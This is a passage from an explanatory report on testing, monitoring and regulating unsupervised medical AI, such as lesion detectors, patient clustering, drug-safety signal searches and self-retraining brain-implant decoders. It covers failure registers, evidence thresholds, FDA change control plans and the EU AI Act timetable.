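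The sepsis system's failure was barely visible in its AUC at first. The AUC dropped only from 0.80 to 0.79 in six months, but the calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 and later to 0.69. This slope is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as the true ones, and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

The decline was more closely linked to missing inputs and late data than to changes in the patients. A hospital can see missing or late data immediately, whereas the final diagnosis took days to weeks. The study found this association in one organisation and does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

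Most anomaly scores are not probabilities, so a hospital can't check their calibration. It can instead track the share of scans that the detector flags and rerun a fixed set of reference scans after every update to a scanner or its software. Either check would have exposed the kidney model's failure on the first day.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody has to act on the results. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits. Hospitals often have to set these limits themselves. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review in which 84% of implementation frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release.

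### A failure register

A failure register is a running list of everything that has gone wrong with a model, from the first stress test onwards. Each entry records what happened, how often, how severe it was and who could notice. Here is how four failures described so far might appear:

| What happened | How often | How severe | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney model called every kidney obstructed after a change of file format | 523 of 523 images | Unnecessary invasive tests, had doctors acted on it | Anyone counting the alarms |
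| Head CT system did not flag an emergency | 44 of 197 emergencies | Longer wait for urgent care | The radiologist who reads the scan |
| Lesion detectors flagged more healthy tissue in older people | All eight detectors in one benchmark | Unnecessary follow-up scans | Someone comparing results by age |
| Speech decoder produced nonsense while its user slept | 3,714 sentences | Low, because the system did not learn from them | The user or a carer, afterwards |

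Judging how often an error happens requires a total as well as a count. The 3,714 sentences came from 19 months of use, and the same number in a week would be alarming. The last column helps to set priorities, because a common error that a radiologist notices at once may do less harm than a rare one that nobody would notice. Whether anyone notices an error also depends on how people use the tool. The radiologist catches a missed emergency if the software only reorders the queue, but not if flagged scans are the only ones anyone reads.

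Each entry should also give the date, the model version and how the team responded. The team can then use the register when preparing later documents. Trial reports that follow CONSORT-AI, the guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI, should include an analysis of error cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British hospitals ran a chest X-ray system silently and used the findings to prepare a formal safety case.

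### What to count, and how much evidence is enough

Error rates are of little use unless they are measured in the right unit. Mahé and colleagues warn that results per point, per slice and per patient are not comparable. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy slices and each scan has 150 slices, 78% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Neighbouring slices tend to share errors, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 1%.

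No published guideline sets minimum tests for the four uses of unsupervised learning described here. The minimums below are a judgement based on failures that researchers have already seen.

| Use | Most harmful error | Unit to count | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding brain lesions | Clearing a scan that shows an urgent lesion | Patient for triage, lesion for outlining | Frozen threshold on unselected scans from other hospitals, misses by lesion size, and a silent evaluation that rechecks cleared scans |
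| Grouping heart patients | Choosing the wrong treatment because of a group that isn't a real type | Patient | The same groups in a new cohort clustered from scratch, better prediction than standard measurements, and a trial before treatment differs by group |
| Finding drug side effects | Treating a false signal as proven, so that people avoid a useful medicine | Drug-event pair | Confirmation in data that don't depend on reports, with a similar drug for comparison |
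| Recalibrating a brain-machine interface | Losing control, or sending a wrong message, without warning | Hour of use, listed separately for each person | Months of live use by several people, comparison with a fixed decoder, and a way to stop that doesn't need the decoder |

In drug safety, missing a real side effect can be as harmful as flagging a false one. However, a search that finds nothing should never count as proof of safety, so the main risk is how people act on the signals it does produce.

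Even 300 hours of use without a loss of control is modest evidence that a brain-machine interface is reliable, because the true rate could still be one loss every 100 hours. At that rate, someone who used the interface seven hours a day would lose control about once a fortnight.

### When the model is a research tool

A wrong output can harm a patient in clinical use, whereas in experimental use the main harm is a false conclusion that other researchers may build on. A laboratory that uses clustering to look for new types of heart disease needs safeguards against choosing the analysis that gives the most exciting answer, but it doesn't need a silent evaluation.

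Chang and colleagues use the example of grouping stars by chemical composition to show how many choices an analysis can involve. They considered three sets of chemical measurements, two ways to fill in missing values, 12 ways to simplify the data, seven versions of clustering and 29 possible numbers of groups. Together these give 14,616 possible analyses, not counting changes to the rules for excluding poor measurements. Earlier studies of such stars had found different numbers of groups, and several concluded that nobody could group them with confidence.

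Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to change their analysis after seeing the results. Before looking at the data, they publish a dated plan in which they state how they will prepare the data, which methods and seeds they will use, how they will choose the number of groups and what result would count as a failure. The plan should allow for the possibility that the data contain no groups. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they report the findings as exploratory.

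The other remedy is replication, ideally in newly collected data. When that is too expensive, Chang and colleagues suggest splitting the data at the start. Researchers then cluster each part separately, train a classifier to reproduce the groups in the first part, and check whether it predicts the groups in the second. Like the stability checks on heart patients, this test can succeed even when the groups are slices of a continuous range. Replication also does not remove a bias that both datasets share.

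Some projects need both kinds of protection. A volunteer who tests a brain implant is taking part in an experiment, but losing control of the cursor still harms them. A lesion detector may be used only to count lesions in a study of ageing. If it raises more false alarms in older people, the study will find an effect of age that comes partly from the software.

### What the reporting guidelines leave out

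Reporting guidelines list what a paper must disclose so that readers can judge it. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items, including how developers chose the threshold, results for important subgroups and where to find the study plan. Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) updated CLAIM, which covers imaging studies, in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care and, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, how people work with the system and preparation for larger trials.

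Metrics Reloaded is meant to help developers choose performance measures that suit the medical task. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025) argue in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* that poor validation is largely why most new methods never reach clinical practice.

All of this helps with lesion detectors, because experts can outline the lesions in a test set, but it fits discovery less well. TRIPOD+AI recommends clearly defining the outcome that the model predicts, but a clustering model doesn't predict an outcome. Several CLAIM criteria concern the reference standard, the accepted right answer, which doesn't exist for an undiscovered type of heart disease. Mahé and colleagues found no validated tool for judging the risk of bias in anomaly detection studies, so they wrote their own checklist.

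Reports on unsupervised models should therefore add:

- how the developers decided that the training cases were healthy
- every step at which labels entered, including tuning and the threshold
- how often the result reappeared with other seeds and samples
- whether the method could have found no groups or no signal
- for a decoder that retrains itself, how often it did so and what would have stopped it

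A complete report can still describe a bad study. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Many reports are also incomplete. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for coronary artery scans, reports 63% average compliance with the CLAIM reporting checklist.

### Do these demands slow useful tools?

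Developers can reasonably object that this testing delays tools that would help people, and a person with ALS may not have years to wait for a better decoder. Large trials are also expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

But most of these tests are quick compared with a large trial. Repeat runs, baselines and stress tests need only computing time and existing data, and the kidney model's first silent trial took five months. Skipping tests also has risks. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff had to deal with those alerts and may have learned to ignore them.

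The objection is stronger against fixed trial sizes. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation and 2,000 in later outcome trials. They justify the 500 partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which is not a statistical reason. If 1% of patients have the disease, a trial of 500 would include about five patients with it, too few to measure sensitivity. For brain implants, even a trial of 500 is not yet feasible.

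The evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily people can reverse it. Software that only moves scans up a queue could go into monitored use after a good silent evaluation. Software that decides which scans nobody reads should need a randomised trial. A decoder update that the user can undo at once could begin with a few volunteers. Doctors can act on an early drug signal while better studies continue if an equally good alternative exists, as with the advice to replace lansoprazole in patients on ceftriaxone.

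## What do regulators ask, and what if the model changes in use?

Regulators want to know what a product is for, how much harm it could do and what evidence supports it. In the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer can change a model after authorisation without a new review if the original review covered the change. That could work for a decoder that recalibrates itself every day. An open-ended lesion detector fits the rules less well, because its developer can't list the diseases it should find. Programs that search drug reports, and much research, normally fall outside device law.

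### US routes for imaging software

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA has three main review routes:

- **510(k):** the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **De Novo:** the device is of a new type and its risk is low or moderate.
- **Premarket approval (PMA):** the device is in the highest-risk class, and the manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence.

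The FDA set out what a submission for AI software should contain, and how manufacturers should manage risk over the product's life, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Such guidance is not binding even when final.

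### What is an anomaly detector for?

Every regulatory route starts from the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the device does and for whom. This is simple for a supervised stroke detector, which flags suspected strokes on adults' head scans and has experts' diagnosis as its reference standard. The natural statement for a detector trained on healthy brains, that it flags anything unusual, can't be tested because no test set contains every abnormality.

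Even the detector's sensitivity depends on the mix of diseases the tester chooses. Suppose it finds 90% of tumours and 30% of multiple sclerosis lesions. The overall sensitivity on the label could be 78% if four in five test cases are tumours, or 42% if one in five is.

A manufacturer could word the claim in several ways:

- **List the diseases.** A claim limited to tumours and strokes is testable, and a similar product may already exist for a 510(k) comparison. But the software will still flag other things, with no evidence of how reliably, and the claim gives up the main advantage of learning from healthy scans.
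- **Name the action.** The Seoul triage system flagged scans that needed urgent attention. Radiologists can judge urgency without a fixed list of diseases, although a test set will contain few examples of each rare emergency.
- **Claim only a comparison.** The software reports how far a scan departs from those of healthy people of similar age on similar scanners. Healthy volunteers are enough to test the false positive rate, but not the sensitivity, and a busy reader may take a red patch on a brain scan for a diagnosis.

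Naming the action seems best for triage because it matches what the hospital will do with the result. A comparison may suit a research tool, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a patient is healthy.

The FDA faces a related problem with software that can answer almost any question. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, test them and monitor them after release. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the approach as competency-based. The FDA would rank devices by how independently they act and how much an error matters. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports this structure in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

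Those two scales would suit lesion detectors. Software that only moves scans up a queue acts with little independence, while software that clears scans without anyone reading them is high on both scales. A test of competence could include diseases that the developer never used for tuning, which would match the detector's real job better than a fixed list would. However, the paper is an early request for views and creates no new regulatory route.

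### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay much the same after authorisation. A manufacturer generally has to file a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change that needs review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A decoder that changed daily could in theory need 365 filings a year for each user.

A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together. The agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to all three routes and recommends that a plan have three parts:

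1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
2. **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change. The FDA divides this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA's draft guidance on plans for all kinds of device would limit a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, according to King & Spalding, a law firm. The plan becomes part of the authorisation. The manufacturer should also state whether the software makes each change automatically or a person has to approve it, according to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy. Plans are generally unsuitable for adding a new patient population or fixing a safety problem, according to The FDA Group, another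 consultancy.

### A plan for a decoder that retrains every day

Suppose a company sells an implanted interface that moves a cursor. Each evening the decoder retrains on the day's recordings, using targets inferred from the cursor's path. The table applies the FDA's approach to this case. Its entries are a judgement, not an FDA ruling.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Limits | Test before use |
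|---|---|---|---|
| Updating each channel's average firing rate | Yes, automatically | Only while signals are intact and the user is active | The cursor stays still when the user rests |
| Retraining the decoder's weights | Probably, automatically | Same algorithm, same electrodes, earlier version kept | A short block of known targets |
| Replacing the decoder's design | Perhaps, with human approval | Same users and same purpose | Old recordings, then live sessions with several users |
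| Adding speech or wheelchair control | Unlikely | – | New submission |
| Offering it to people with a different condition | No | – | New submission with new clinical data |

It makes more sense to set limits on the cursor's performance than on how far retraining may move the weights in a day. T5's decoders differed by a median of 41° within a day, so a 30° cap on weight changes would probably have blocked more than half of his ordinary updates.

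Performance has to be compared with a fixed standard, such as the level the company showed at authorisation. If each daily update is allowed to make the cursor up to 2% slower than the day before, the cursor could be 81% slower after 30 days (1.02³⁰ = 1.81) without any update failing the test.

The daily test can take a minute, with 20 known targets at three seconds each. If the company required all 20 to succeed, a good decoder that reaches 95% of targets would fail on 64% of days. If it required at least 17, the good decoder would pass on 98% of days, while one that had fallen to 70% would pass on about 11%. The worse decoder would pass on two consecutive days about 1% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

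This minute of testing uses labels because a decoder's own predictions are not a reliable check on its accuracy, so the system would no longer be fully unsupervised. The protocol would also have to specify what happens after a failure.

The numbers would be the hardest part to justify. The pass mark of 17 comes from simple probability, but the acceptable speed and the safe interval between tests have to come from trials with several people. According to RAPS, the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a plan before submitting it, particularly for certain kinds of device, including implantable ones.

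### Trials of implants

Change control plans are part of applications to sell a device. To test an unapproved implant in people, a company needs an investigational device exemption, which lets it run a trial under FDA oversight. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation covers laboratory and animal testing and the design of these trials.

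The first trials are often early feasibility studies, which enrol a few people before the design is final, when further laboratory work can't answer the remaining questions. Under its 2013 guidance on these studies, the FDA lets a sponsor agree in advance on the tests that an expected design change must pass. This is close to a change control plan, but for a device still under study.

Connect-One is a current study of the Connexus implant, made by the Texas company Paradromics. The implant records from individual neurons and turns intended speech into text or a synthetic voice. The FDA authorised the study in November 2025, and surgeons at the University of Michigan placed the first long-term implant in June 2026. The company says its first participant now uses it independently to speak, send messages and make phone calls. In October the FDA dropped the requirement that participants live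 within a four-hour drive of one of the three study sites.

The FDA also agreed to a form of advance approval that lets Paradromics connect participants' own laptops, tablets and phones once it completes an agreed testing process, without asking about each device, as Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*. This is a simpler case than daily retraining because engineers can test a laptop on a bench before a participant uses it, but they can only test a new decoder with the person whose brain it reads.

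An early feasibility study can find serious problems but can't show that they are rare. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety evidence on implanted interfaces and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of participants, incomplete long-term follow-up and different ways of counting exposure. A limit on decoder updates that worked for the first few participants would therefore need checking in a larger trial.

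### Europe's two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to diagnostic software and implants. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Active implants are in class III, the highest risk class. Manufacturers of these devices need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks compliance.

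Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI devices. Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable:

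- **27 July 2026:** the amending regulation entered into force.
- **2 August 2027:** the European Commission must specify by this date which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices, a year later than planned.

The delay gives the EU time to produce technical standards. Manufacturers that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

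Assessors are also in short supply. Existing notified bodies for devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Team-NB, their European association, warns that they may then need a new designation.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed handling AI requirements for medical devices mainly through device law, but Parliament and the Council kept these devices fully under the AI Act. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, treats the proposed exemption as rejected, while Taylor Wessing expects the question to come up again in the pending revision of device law.

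The most useful duty for lesion detectors may be that training and test data must suit the intended purpose and represent the people on whom the system will be used. A detector trained mostly on adults under 35 and sold for use in older patients would be hard to defend. But data can be called representative only once the manufacturer has stated the purpose, so the open-ended detector has the same problem in Europe as in the US.

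The AI Act treats learning after sale much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. As the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later learning. A decoder that retrains on its own mistakes poses almost exactly this risk. Device law has its own approval rules for changes that affect safety, so the manufacturer would have to satisfy both laws.

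The transition rule could have an awkward effect. If a company puts a detector on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties generally apply only after it significantly changes the design. A company that finds too many false alarms in older people might then hesitate to redesign the detector, since the improvement would bring in the full set of duties. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

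### Drug safety falls under different rules

A program that searches millions of reports for suspicious drug-event pairs doesn't diagnose or treat a particular patient, so it is not normally a medical device. Drug companies are still legally required to collect and assess side effects and report them on time, whatever software they use. Guidance on the software itself consists mainly of principles.

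The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which advises on drug safety, set out principles for AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, in a 2025 report. They include oversight that matches the risk, human supervision, checks of validity and robustness, transparency, privacy and fairness. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles for AI across a medicine's life, including safety monitoring. One is a clear context of use, a statement of what the model does and which decision it supports.

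A program's intended use is easier to state for drug reports than for brain scans, because a company can say that the program proposes drug-event pairs for experts to investigate, without predicting which pairs it will find. The risk also depends on what happens to the pairs the program doesn't propose. If experts still run their usual searches, a poor program wastes their time. If the program replaces those searches or discards reports as duplicates, it can hide a real side effect.

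Human supervision works only if people can keep up, and experts can't realistically review tens of thousands of pairs of drugs and possible side effects. A company should therefore decide how many signals its staff can investigate and measure what the program misses at that limit, using known side effects as an imperfect guide.

When a company retrains a clustering model on new reports, a signal under investigation may disappear because its reports have moved to another cluster. The safest approach is to run the old and new versions on the same reports, explain any lost signals and keep the old results. Neither set of principles includes a pass mark for this comparison.

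### Research outside device law

Much of the work in this field is research on stored data, which device law normally doesn't cover. The same program can fall under that law once someone uses its output for a patient.

| Activity normally outside device law | What could bring it inside |
|---|---|
| Clustering stored heart scans to look for types of disease | Assigning a patient to a group to choose treatment |
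| Testing a lesion detector on old scans | Showing its output to the patient's doctors |
| Searching drug reports for signals | Warning a doctor about one patient's medicines |
| Testing a decoder on old recordings | Connecting it to a volunteer's implant |

US law exempts some software from medical device regulation if it gives doctors a recommendation whose basis they can check for themselves, but this exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Studies of many non-invasive diagnostic tests are exempt from most US rules on investigational devices if doctors confirm the results by an established method. A silent evaluation of a lesion detector will often qualify for this second exemption, though researchers may still need ethical approval and must protect patients' data.

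The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts development before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 amendments let makers of AI medical devices run such tests outside regulatory sandboxes (supervised programmes), subject to safeguards and the existing rules on device studies.

EU device law lets hospitals make devices, including models, for their own patients under certain conditions, for example that no equivalent product on the market meets the need. In the US, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use, rather than leave them unregulated or treat them as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a framework would matter for unsupervised models because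 hospitals can train them on their own unlabelled scans.
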